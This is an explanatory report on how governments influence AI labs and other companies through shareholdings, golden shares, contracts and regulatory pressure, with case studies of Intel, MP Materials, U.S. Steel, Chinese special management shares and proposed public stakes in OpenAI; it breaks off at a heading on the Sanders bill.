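# Government pressure on AI developers through shareholding and regulation, and the independence of AI labs from the state

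## What independence from the state means for an AI lab

A government can influence an AI company by owning part of it, or by controlling the permissions and contracts the company needs and the penalties it faces. In the United States, both kinds of influence grew quickly during 2025 and 2026. Critics worry that a government that owns shares in an AI company will regulate it too gently, and that official pressure will distort the company's decisions about which models are safe to release or use. Supporters of public control reply that private executives should not decide matters of national security and public safety alone.

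The companies in question are frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) defines frontier models as the most advanced foundation models, which are trained on large datasets and can be used for many different tasks. US defence and intelligence agencies, for example, have reportedly used Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. When a lab decides to release such a model, it enables many uses at once, some of them dangerous.

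In August 2025 the US government took a stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel. By December 2026 it had stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) covers a possible offer of shares by OpenAI. In February 2026 the Defense Department had a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use and declared the company a supply-chain risk. This is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it can bar the supplier's products from government systems. In June the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models for 18 days. By December six companies were working out dates with the White House for outside audits and other controls under a joint accord, as described in Reuters' *US administration officials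 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### Who decides on a release

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect directors, who appoint and supervise a chief executive. The executives run the business and normally decide whether to launch a product. Frontier labs keep this basic arrangement and add some checks for models that could do serious harm.

At Anthropic, staff draft a report on the risks of the company's models. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then have the final say on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, afterwards. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the argument for going ahead rests largely on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other developers already impose.

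Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee on safety and security oversees those decisions. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the commercial company. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told Fortune (2025) that it can request delays until the company meets certain conditions. He later testified in court that it had formally done so twice, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026). That campaign group, a critic of OpenAI's restructuring, doubts that a committee of part-time directors has enough staff for the job.

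Shareholders seldom vote on an individual model, but they influence the people who decide. An equity stake, or part-ownership of a company through its shares, usually combines cash-flow rights with control rights. Cash-flow rights entitle the holder to dividends and any rise in the value of the shares. Control rights allow the holder to vote, appoint directors, veto decisions or obtain inside information. Lawyers can separate the two. A golden share, such as the one the US government obtained in U.S. Steel in 2025, carries a veto over named decisions and little or no claim on profits. The owner of a passive stake has cash-flow rights but either lacks control rights or has agreed not to use them. A state can hold shares directly or through a public wealth fund, which keeps assets for citizens and may pay them dividends.

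A regulator applies the law to companies it does not run. It may demand information, inspect, grant or refuse permission, and impose penalties. No statute covers every case in advance, so officials also have regulatory discretion, the freedom to decide how, when and against whom to apply a rule.

The United States has no obvious regulator for frontier AI. California has a Transparency in Frontier AI Act, but the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests only the models that labs submit voluntarily. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a think-tank memo, gives the centre's budget as $15 million and objects that labs can withdraw at any time. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that rejected a licensing system and created a voluntary route for testing before release, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. CBS News'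 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised its testing framework in August but had still not published it in September. A federal official who wants to stop a release therefore has to use a power that Congress created for another purpose, such as export control, or ask the lab to hold the model back voluntarily.

### Safety judgement, leverage and independence

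A safety judgement is a decision, based on risk, about whether to train, release, restrict or withdraw a model, or to refuse a use of it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers similar decisions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), companies that sign the code base their "go/no-go decisions for model development, release, and use" on whether the risks are acceptable. A safety judgement can be wrong, as when a lab holds back a harmless model out of excessive caution. Delaying a launch to avoid clashing with a competitor's is not a safety judgement, because the decision is not based on risk.

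These decisions leave much room for argument. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company compares test results with preset thresholds, but that the final determination is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Passing certain tests can help rule out a danger, but reaching a warning score does not prove that the danger exists. Two competent people could read the same results and disagree, so an outside party could sway the decision without anyone breaking a rule or falsifying a number.

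Leverage is the power to harm a company for refusing a request. It can work without being used, since an executive who expects to lose an export licence may give way before an official says anything. A company is independent in a given decision when it can decide on the merits and no outside party can seriously harm it for its answer. How serious the harm is depends on the company. Losing a $200 million contract could put a small start-up out of business but have little effect on a large lab.

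An AI lab can be independent of the state in some decisions and not in others, as Anthropic appears to have been in the second half of 2026. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had put off training a new model for at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. By that account, the choice was Anthropic's own. Anthropic also used to choose who could use Mythos, its cybersecurity model. But Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that government officials had taken over that decision. The White House called participation voluntary. If CNBC's sources are right, Anthropic could decide when to train its next model but had lost some of its freedom to choose who could use Mythos, so calling the company either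 "independent" or "captured" would be misleading.

A claim that a lab is independent should specify from whom, because investors, like governments, can penalise a lab for a safety judgement. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that its directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security. Not For Private Gain regards this as the most important concession in the settlement, because it keeps stockholders' financial interests out of those decisions. The attorneys general won it through their power over the restructuring, so government leverage made OpenAI's directors more independent of investors. Conversely, a lab that gets its money from private customers and public markets is less vulnerable to losing a government contract but more vulnerable to a falling share price.

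### From persuasion to nationalisation

Officials who only persuade give reasons, and the company can refuse without expecting to be punished. American courts have had to distinguish persuasion from coercion, mostly in free speech cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) lists four factors courts have considered: the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. The Supreme Court treated these as guideposts in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The head of New York's financial regulator had allegedly told an insurer that it could avoid liability for unrelated infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices held unanimously that an offer of leniency, like a threat, can be coercive.

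A general law applies to every company in a defined class, and each company can know its duties in advance. Labs do not necessarily oppose such laws, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic treats independence as a right to do whatever it likes. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) supported mandatory national safety requirements on OpenAI's behalf. Anthropic's Amodei wants Congress to let the government temporarily halt development of advanced systems.

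Like a general law, an individual order rests on legal authority, but an official issues it to one company. The Commerce Department's June restriction on Anthropic's models is an example. Such an order may be justified, because a danger can exist in only one model. But it leaves officials more discretion than a general law does, and the company cannot easily show that they would have treated a competitor the same way.

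Jawboning is informal official pressure on a company to do something the official has not ordered by law. *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026) gives an example from the early 1960s, when critics accused President Kennedy of jawboning for threatening steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to stop them from raising prices. Lakier accepts that some informal pressure serves democracy by making powerful companies respond to public concerns. She objects when officials use threats or promised benefits to get around constitutional limits on their formal powers.

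Soft nationalisation is growing state control over private companies by means short of taking them into public ownership. The term refers to an accumulation of measures, not to any single safety rule or government contract. The essay *Soft Nationalization*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, popularised this sense among AI policy researchers. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* uses "soft" nationalisation more narrowly, to mean equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships. In the broader sense, a stake is one possible instrument, and a government can gain a great deal of control without buying any shares.

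Full nationalisation gives the state both ownership and control of a lab. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues for turning the two companies into government agencies that produce AI as a public good. Such a lab would have no independence from the state unless a statute protected its managers, as many countries protect their central bankers.

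### Four cases

If the law requires every frontier lab to test its models for dangerous abilities before release, and penalizes labs that don't, a lab has no independence on whether to test. It may keep nearly all its independence on what to do with the results, because the penalty does not depend on what the lab concludes. OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy California's act and the European code, and under that framework the company still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Third Way would bar a model that fails a government review from public release, which would move the final decision to a public body. The case for doing so depends on how good the reviewers are and how much harm a lab's mistake could cause. Labs would lose independence, but the loss would be open and equal for all of them.

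When an official asks a lab's chief executive for a delay, whether the request is persuasion or jawboning depends on what the official could do after a refusal and whether the executive has reason to expect it. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in late June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. The Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic were still in force that week, and OpenAI's executives could have had them in mind without any official mentioning them. But OpenAI may have complied because its staff found the security concerns convincing, rather than out of fear. In *Vullo* the Supreme Court observed that the greater and more direct an official's authority, the less free a person will feel to disregard a directive. That case concerned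 speech, and a request to delay a product on security grounds may not raise the same constitutional question, but the observation about authority still applies.

In another case, a government department dislikes a lab's terms of use and lets its contract lapse, as buyers often do. Whether the lab loses independence depends on how much income it loses. The Defense Department's 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million. Figures collected by Harris and Cho put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $14 billion by February 2026 and above $47 billion by May. At either rate, the contract's full value was less than 1.5% of a year's revenue, a loss Anthropic could bear for the sake of a principle. A lab that sold mainly to the military could not bear to lose its contract, so the same lawful decision would give the state strong leverage over it.

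A government buyer can also put pressure on an AI lab by penalizing the lab's other customers. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Because such a ban covers sales that don't involve the department, a lab that refuses the department's terms can lose far more than the value of the original contract. The ban also relies on contractors to enforce the department's position. A federal judge permanently blocked it in August, while an appeals court in September let the department continue removing Anthropic's products from its own systems. The judges applied statutes and constitutional rights and did not measure leverage, but their rulings match the distinction between a buyer's own purchases and those of other customers.

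### The regulator's judgement and the lab's

State involvement can distort the judgement of both the regulator and the lab. The regulator's judgement is at risk when the state stands to gain from the companies it oversees. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compared the government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams", CBS News reported, and Democratic lawmakers have complained that nothing prevents the government's holdings from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions. In AI, the fear is that officials might approve a risky model because a delay would reduce the value of the government's shares. The lab's judgement is at risk when the penalty for refusing the state's demands is too severe. Its executives might then release a model they consider unsafe, or withhold one they consider safe.

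Government leniency towards a lab and government pressure on its executives can each occur without the other. If a public wealth fund held a passive stake in a lab, ministers would gain from a rising share price and might go easy on the company, but the stake itself would give them no vote to use as pressure on its executives. The reverse allegedly happened at the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026. Its board had removed Jensen Huang as chief executive and reinstated him less than two weeks later, under what Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* describes as alleged intense lobbying from the White House. The government owned no stake in Nvidia, so if the allegation is true, officials swayed the board without ownership, though on the choice of a chief executive rather than a safety judgement.

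A measure that protects the government's judgement of a lab may do nothing to protect the lab's own decisions from government pressure. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and safety committee in September 2026 while he was also a senior adviser at CAISI. The foundation announced that he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government role. The recusal keeps his tie to OpenAI from biasing the government's tests, but it doesn't affect whether the government could press OpenAI to change a decision.

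In a dispute between a state and an AI lab, either side may be the more cautious one. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use Claude than Anthropic did, but in June 2026 officials held back models that Anthropic had judged ready. Some requests are hard to classify as cautious or not. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that in September the White House asked the two labs to keep new models from British testers until it was sure that the American systems were secure. This is a form of restraint, because fewer people would have access to the models. But labs also learn about their mistakes from outside testing, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it examined. A lab that agreed to the request might protect its model from theft but release it with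 more undiscovered faults.

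## What a government gains by holding shares in a company

A company can give a government cash-flow rights without control rights, or the reverse. What officials can do with a stake therefore depends more on the terms of the deal than on the percentage the government owns.

### The rights in a shareholding

Cash-flow rights mainly give officials a reason to want the company to prosper, without any power to give it instructions. The sums can be large and unstable. Lincicome (2026), in *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, notes that Intel's share price rose more than sixfold in the ten months after the US government bought in, then fell almost 40% between June and August 2026. Lincicome, who works at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, and criticizes the government's stakes, adds that taxpayers gain nothing until the government sells.

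A government that holds voting shares can help elect directors and vote on mergers and changes to the company's charter, its founding document. With enough votes, it could remove directors who had refused a request, but it usually couldn't use those votes to order the company to release or withdraw a product.

A board seat lets a government official hear about a company's plans while they can still change. Even as one of ten directors, the official can influence a decision by objecting early, despite losing every vote. American law limits how a government nominee may use the seat, because directors owe loyalty to the company and its stockholders, regardless of who nominated them.

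Unlike a vote, a veto lets its holder block a decision without allies. The holder cannot use it to initiate decisions, but can trade consent for something else, so a veto over factory closures might also give an official a say over wages or investment.

Inside information is useful mainly because it comes early. A regulator can often demand documents by law, but has to know what to ask for. A shareholder with a contractual right to board papers would learn of a planned launch or merger before the company announced it, and could apply pressure while the company could still change its plans privately. Even a small stockholder has some access. Richard Paisner, an Intel stockholder who is suing over the government's stake, used Delaware company law to obtain internal documents from the company.

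A large shareholder can also threaten to sell. A big sale may push the share price down and make raising money more expensive for the company, and a sale by a government may suggest that the company has lost official favour. But the seller loses money as well. Lincicome thinks the US government is unlikely to sell, because private investors would abandon the companies too. A shareholder can instead threaten to buy more shares, which would bring it closer to the number of votes needed to block or win a decision. A warrant, which is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, makes those purchases cheaper when the market price has risen.

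### A worked example

Many technology companies give their founders extra votes. Suppose a company has 20 founder shares with ten votes each and 80 ordinary shares with one vote each. The founder shares carry 200 of the 280 votes, but every share has the same claim on profits.

| Government holding | Share of profits | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ordinary shares | 5% | 5 | 1.8% |
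| 5 founder shares | 5% | 50 | 17.9% |
| 50 ordinary shares | 50% | 50 | 17.9% |
| 10 founder and 40 ordinary shares | 50% | 140 | 50% |

The stake sizes in the table match two proposals for AI companies. OpenAI has suggested giving the government a 5% stake, a proposal Patterson and Mallaby discuss in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill calls for a 50% stake, as described in The Daily Signal's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026).

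With five ordinary shares, the government would have 1.8% of the 280 votes and could affect only a very close contest. With half of every class of shares, it would have 140 votes. If a proposal needed a majority of all 280 votes, the government could block it but would be one vote short of the 141 needed to pass it. If the company counted only the votes cast, the government would win by 140 to 139 if the owner of just one other ordinary share didn't vote.

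A government's influence over a company depends on the type of shares it holds as much as the number. A company that handed over 50 ordinary shares would give the government half its profits but less than a fifth of its votes. The founders would receive a fifth of the profits but keep 71% of the votes, so they could outvote the government at every shareholder meeting.

Suppose the company instead issues the government a single golden share, with no claim on profits and no ordinary vote. The charter forbids the company to move its headquarters without the consent of the golden share's owner. The distribution of the 280 votes doesn't change, but the other shareholders couldn't authorise a move even if they voted unanimously. The government has put almost no money at stake and can veto a move, but the share gives it no control over decisions the charter doesn't list.

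### Intel

The Intel stake is nearly the opposite case, as it involved a great deal of money but gave the government very few control rights. In August 2025 Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares, about 9.9% of its stock, to the Commerce Department. The government paid with $8.9 billion it had already awarded to the company. According to Intel (2025), $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence. The average price was $20.47 a share, below the market price at the time.

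The department received some of the shares immediately. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a report to the securities regulator, another 158.7 million went into escrow, where a third party holds them until the Secure Enclave payments arrive. If some payments never arrive, for whatever reason, the department gets half of the remaining shares for nothing and Intel cancels the rest. The department could therefore receive as many as 79 million free shares if it made none of the payments.

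The department has no board seat and no governance or information rights. It must also vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any that the board opposes. There are exceptions for votes that would:

- breach the agreement or the warrant;
- end or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government; or
- seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the deal.

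The department also does not have to vote in a way that breaks the law. In ordinary business, the government's votes strengthen Intel's directors. If everyone votes, an opponent of the board needs support from about 55.5% of the other shares to reach half of the total. Paisner objects to this arrangement in the *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), arguing that Intel could have given the department nonvoting stock and that the directors took the voting power for themselves.

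A warrant gives the department more influence over whether Intel sells its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. For five years the department may buy a further 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of that business. If Intel sold the foundry when its shares traded at $60, the department could buy at a discount of $40 a share, worth about $9.6 billion in total, and the other stockholders would bear the cost through dilution. Intel may still sell, which a golden share would let the government forbid, but the higher its share price, the more the sale would cost the other stockholders.

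The department also accepted limits on selling its shares, which weaken any threat to sell. It could not transfer them for the first year, and after that it can do so only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks sells to many investors. This means an official can't simply transfer the whole block to one of Intel's competitors.

The government gave up some control in return for the shares. According to Paisner, the original grant agreement released money when Intel met construction milestones and let the department withhold or cancel payments if Intel failed to finish a project in time. The new agreement freed Intel from those obligations as far as the law allowed, apart from Secure Enclave. It also cancelled the government's rights to reclaim $2.2 billion it had already paid or to share in profits from it. A passive shareholder can't withhold money from Intel for missing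 a deadline, as the department could under the grant agreement.

Intel nevertheless warned investors that the government's shares, together with its "substantial additional powers with respect to the laws and regulations" that affect Intel, might limit the company's freedom. It also described two risks that do not depend on how the department votes. Other companies might hesitate to enter strategic deals with Intel, and the shareholding might bring it under additional rules on foreign subsidies outside the United States, where it earned 76% of its 2024 revenue.

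### MP Materials

The government's shares are a small part of its relationship with MP Materials, the only rare-earth mining company producing in the United States. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock, which it can convert into common shares at an initial price of $30.03 each. It also received a warrant to buy common shares at the same initial price, MP Materials announced. If the department converted its preferred stock and fully exercised the warrant, it would own about 15% of the common stock, according to *MP Materials lands multi-billion Pentagon deal*. That stake could influence a close vote but would be far from a majority.

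The department's other commitments include a $150 million loan, up to $350 million for more preferred stock, a ten-year price floor for two rare-earth metals, and a ten-year agreement to buy magnets from a planned factory, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Under the terms that MP Materials (2025) filed with the securities regulator, the department will calculate what it owes on the price guarantee each quarter, per kilogram of metal. Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025), in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*, add that the deal includes profit-sharing and argue that it could make American rare-earth magnets globally competitive.

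If MP Materials refused a Pentagon request, its managers would have more to fear from a dispute over the loan, the price floor or the magnet contract than from the Pentagon's 15% of the votes. Those contracts bind the Pentagon too, so an official can't withdraw them at will. But the company's income now depends on how this one customer interprets them over ten years, and it still would if the Pentagon sold every share.

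### The golden share in U.S. Steel

The Japanese company Nippon Steel wanted to buy U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion, and the US government could block the sale on national security grounds. In June 2025, the companies resolved this by agreeing to a national security agreement and giving the government a golden share, formally the Class G Preferred Stock. The share carries "no direct financial stake", according to the Cato Institute's *The Year America Went Kinda Socialist*. S&P Global reported that the government may appoint one independent director.

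U.S. Steel can't move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, shift production or jobs abroad, or close factories without the government's consent, according to Fortune (2025). Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) lists restrictions on the Granite City Works in Illinois through 2027 and on cuts to base salaries through 2030, and a veto over reducing or delaying $10.8 billion of promised investment. The company also needs consent to buy an American competitor or supplier.

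The charter quoted by Spotlight PA (2025) requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while Trump is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at other times. The White House replied that the share belongs to whoever is president, but the clause names only Trump. In a letter of November 2025, Trump wrote that he held the share and delegated its powers to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce. Kimmitt's staff can study a closure before the government decides on it, though the president can presumably replace his designee.

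The administration used the power within three months. In September 2025, Trump invoked the golden share to keep U.S. Steel from stopping production at Granite City, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Paoli (2025) in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*. Lincicome calls the plant antiquated and treats the episode as proof that the government's stakes have corrupted business decisions. People in Granite City might reasonably see it as the purpose of the deal, since Nippon had accepted the condition in order to buy the company. The share carries no claim on profits, but it still let the government change what a large company did with a factory.

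### How many stakes there are

The Cato Institute's figure of 41 companies covers a mixture of such arrangements, many of them unfinished. The institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* lists 22 deals as only announced, 15 as closed and four as partly closed. The total has grown quickly, from 31 in August 2026, according to Lincicome, to 40 in October, according to the Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*.

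Cato's researchers count a company if the government acquired, or tried to acquire, an interest in the company itself. They leave out the aluminium producer Alcoa because the Pentagon invested in one of its projects and not in Alcoa. They count a company once even if several agencies made deals with it. They also exclude investments that the US International Development Finance Corporation, the government's development bank, made under a power Congress gave it in 2018. The golden share in U.S. Steel and the stake in Intel each count as one company, although only the Intel stake gives the government a claim on profits. The total therefore measures how often the administration has sought ownership, but does not measure the value of the holdings or the control they carry.

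The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington’s Growing Portfolio* counted thirty announced deals worth $26.7 billion. Six were made by the development bank, and Cato would omit them. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) found that some of the thirty were closer to outlines than to contracts, such as nine quantum computing deals that the Commerce Department announced in a single week. No official list settles which count is best, and a Treasury spokesperson told Fortune that agencies report their holdings "in different ways", depending on the law behind each one.

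### China's special management shares

China has used small stakes for control more systematically. Its "special management shares", also known as golden shares, usually give a state body about 1% of a company or one of its subsidiaries. A 1% stake ordinarily carries little voting power, but according to Sayari, a company that sells data on corporate ownership, the rights attached to these shares can include vetoes over strategic decisions, a board appointment and approval of content. The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023) reports that China's media regulator advised state groups in 2016 to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and a right to review content.

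Sayari (2026) suggests that the government at first wanted to let media companies attract private and foreign investment while keeping some influence over them. As companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent gained data and control over what people read and watched, the shares became a more important tool of control.

The best evidence concerns share purchases and board appointments. According to Oman Observer's *China's golden tech grab*, the social media company Weibo sold 1% to an entity owned by the China Internet Investment Fund in April 2020. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had set up the fund with the finance ministry. According to the trade publication Asia Fund Managers, a fund connected to the regulator also bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and chose one of the subsidiary's three directors, a Communist Party member named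 Wu Shugang. He has a say in strategy, acquisitions and the allocation of profits, and some control over content. In January 2023 an entity under the regulator's investment fund acquired 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, according to Chinese business records. The subsidiary appointed a director named Zhou Mo. A mid-level official at the regulator has the same name.

There is much less evidence of what these directors have done with their powers. The Irish Times found that the government's rights were unclear in many of the deals. People familiar with the Alibaba purchase told the newspaper that the regulator wanted tighter control over content on a video service and a web browser, but this doesn't show whether it used its stake to get that control. A student brief at GW Law cautiously says that the shares give the government control, "or at least the option of it".

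China's state internet fund has bought into more than 40 technology companies, including the AI company SenseTime, but most of these investments do not appear to carry the special rights of a golden share. The Chinese government already had strong powers over these companies, and used fines and sanctions against them before it turned to shares. A board seat probably lets the government learn of a company's plans earlier and object before the company acts, which would make some punishments unnecessary.

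### Influence from the shares and influence from elsewhere

The government did not yet own its stake in Intel when it put pressure on the company in August 2025, which suggests that the stake is not proof of what shareholding lets a president do, though it is often cited as such. On August 5, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Intel's chairman with questions about the Chinese investments of the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. Two days later Trump called for Tan's resignation. On August 11, Tan went to the White House and met Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the treasury secretary. The board met on August 14, 20 and 22, and Intel announced the agreement on the stake after the last meeting, 17 days after Cotton's letter.

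The government's leverage over Intel came from other sources. By late June Intel had received $2.2 billion in grants and had requested another $850 million that it had earned but not been paid. Paisner cites a Bloomberg report from March that Lutnick had signalled he could withhold promised grants, and Intel itself had told investors that government actions made the timing of payments uncertain. Trump also put personal pressure on Tan by publicly demanding his dismissal. He later said that Tan had come in "wanting to keep his job" and had ended up giving the country $10 billion.

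Paisner calls this extortion, but he is the plaintiff, and no court has endorsed his account. The public version of the complaint also blacks out much of what the directors discussed. The Commerce Department moved the lawsuit from Delaware's Chancery Court to a federal court in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Trump had reason to present himself as a hard bargainer, and Intel's directors had business reasons to agree, since the company had lost $19 billion in 2024 and the deal promised faster payment and fewer obligations. Although the timing cannot show how much each consideration mattered to the board, it does show that a president can press a company over its chief executive and obtain a tenth of its stock, using powers he has before the government owns any shares.

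The government also held no shares in Nvidia when the board reinstated Jensen Huang as CEO. Vice President JD Vance lobbied the directors the weekend before. WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* quotes Trump telling CNBC that the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do". According to The Standard's *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO*, Trump said the board had asked whether Huang's return would create a national security problem, and the administration said it would not. A private shareholder could hardly have given the directors that answer. It may have persuaded them without any threat, although they also knew that the government controls where Nvidia may sell its chips. Trump has since raised the idea of a federal stake in the company.

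Some of the government's influence over these companies doesn't depend on its shares and would remain if it sold them. At Intel, officials could still delay Secure Enclave payments or criticise the chief executive. At MP Materials, the government would still be the lender and a major customer. Most companies on Cato's list had contracts, grants, loans or research agreements with a federal agency or laboratory before the administration announced its first equity deal, so much of the government's influence over them predates its ownership.

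U.S. Steel is the clearest American case of influence that comes from the share itself, although officials had to use their power to block Nippon's purchase to get that share. The blocking power would have ended once the government approved the deal, but the golden share gave the government lasting control over factory closures. Without it, Trump would have needed some other legal power, or a threat, to keep the Granite City plant open.

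Shares can also change how officials use their existing powers. Sandler observes in *State Capitalism in America* that the departments with stakes have promised to use state power to raise the value of their investments. Lincicome gives a possible example. When Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, visited the White House in August 2025 to ask for a tariff exemption, Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed him to have Apple's chips made in Intel's factories. Apple received the exemption, and ten months later Trump announced a deal between the two companies. In this account, officials' leverage over Apple came from the tariff. Owning Intel shares might have given them a motive to use it, but Lincicome dates the visit only to the month in which the government acquired its Intel stake, so the visit may have come first. An administration that wanted more American chipmaking also had reason to help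 Intel anyway.

Some Democrats see the stakes as a source of future leverage. Doug Farrar, a former official of the Federal Trade Commission, said that holdings in the AI supply chain could be useful to a later president who "wants to seriously regulate this industry". The Intel agreement requires the Commerce Department to vote with the board on most questions, so a president would find it difficult to use the shares this way through shareholder votes. But the department may amend the agreement on its own authority to comply with future changes in federal law, so Congress could pass a law that lets the government act as a more active owner.

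## The proposals for public stakes in AI companies

By early December 2026, no frontier lab had announced an agreement to give or sell shares to the US government. The proposals for public stakes in AI companies range from a complete bill to a remark in an interview. OpenAI has reportedly offered the government 5% of its shares. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would take half of every large AI company. Anthropic has mainly suggested taxes to fund payments to the public. President Trump has said he might take stakes in the labs, and in late November he raised the idea of taking one in Nvidia.

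| | OpenAI's offer | Sanders's bill | Anthropic's taxes | Nvidia stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives | OpenAI, and other leading AI companies if they agree | Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts | AI companies or investors | Nvidia |
| How much | 5% of shares | 50% of every class of shares | No rate proposed | No figure reported |
| Votes | Not reported | Yes | None | Not reported |
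| Who manages it | A fund like Alaska's | A seven-member commission | The government, like other taxes | Undecided |
| Use of the money | Public dividends | Direct payments and public services | Income support if AI displaces many workers | Returns for taxpayers |
| Law needed | Probably an act of Congress | An act of Congress | An act of Congress | Unclear |
| Status | Preliminary talks, no deal announced | Introduced, not passed | Policy idea | White House discussion only |

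### OpenAI's fund and the 5% offer

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first pitched government shareholding to Trump in early 2025, according to unnamed sources in NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. OpenAI proposed a related idea in an April 2026 policy paper. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes its call for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund could buy long-term assets in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt the technology. OpenAI left policymakers and companies to work out together where the initial money would come from. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

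The Financial Times reported a more specific offer on July 2, 2026. According to a Reuters summary on CTV News, OpenAI's executives suggested that leading American AI companies each put 5% of their equity into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund. Alaska started that state-owned fund with oil revenue, and it pays residents a yearly dividend. Altman had discussed the stake with Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, but a person familiar with the talks confirmed "very preliminary" conversations to Axios (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*).

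At a valuation of $852 billion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth about $42.6 billion. If a fund paid out 5% of that each year, every American would get roughly $6. The payment would grow if OpenAI's value rose or other companies joined, but few seem eager to. Semafor reported in June that executives at Microsoft and Meta had been unenthusiastic about the idea. A person familiar with the matter told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration.

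The accounts of the offer don't mention voting rights, so the stake could be passive or come with control rights. Officials also disagreed about who should hold any shares. Semafor's sources said that Bessent wanted to use them to fund Trump Accounts, government-backed investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Someone would have to decide how a sovereign fund voted its shares, whereas no single official would necessarily control the votes if the shares were spread across millions of individual accounts.

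The legal route is also uncertain. The Intel deal relied on existing chip subsidies, whereas Axios expects a deal with the labs to need a new act of Congress. Even if OpenAI gave its shares away, the government would need a fund with legal authority to hold them. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but they abandoned the idea that year because of concerns over the national debt, according to Semafor. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute says that an executive order cannot create such a fund, as quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

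A stake also might not produce cash. Many AI companies spend their profits instead of paying them to shareholders, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor that he expected no normal dividends "for a very long time". Until the companies paid dividends, a fund that wanted to send people money would have to sell shares or borrow against them.

### The Sanders bill

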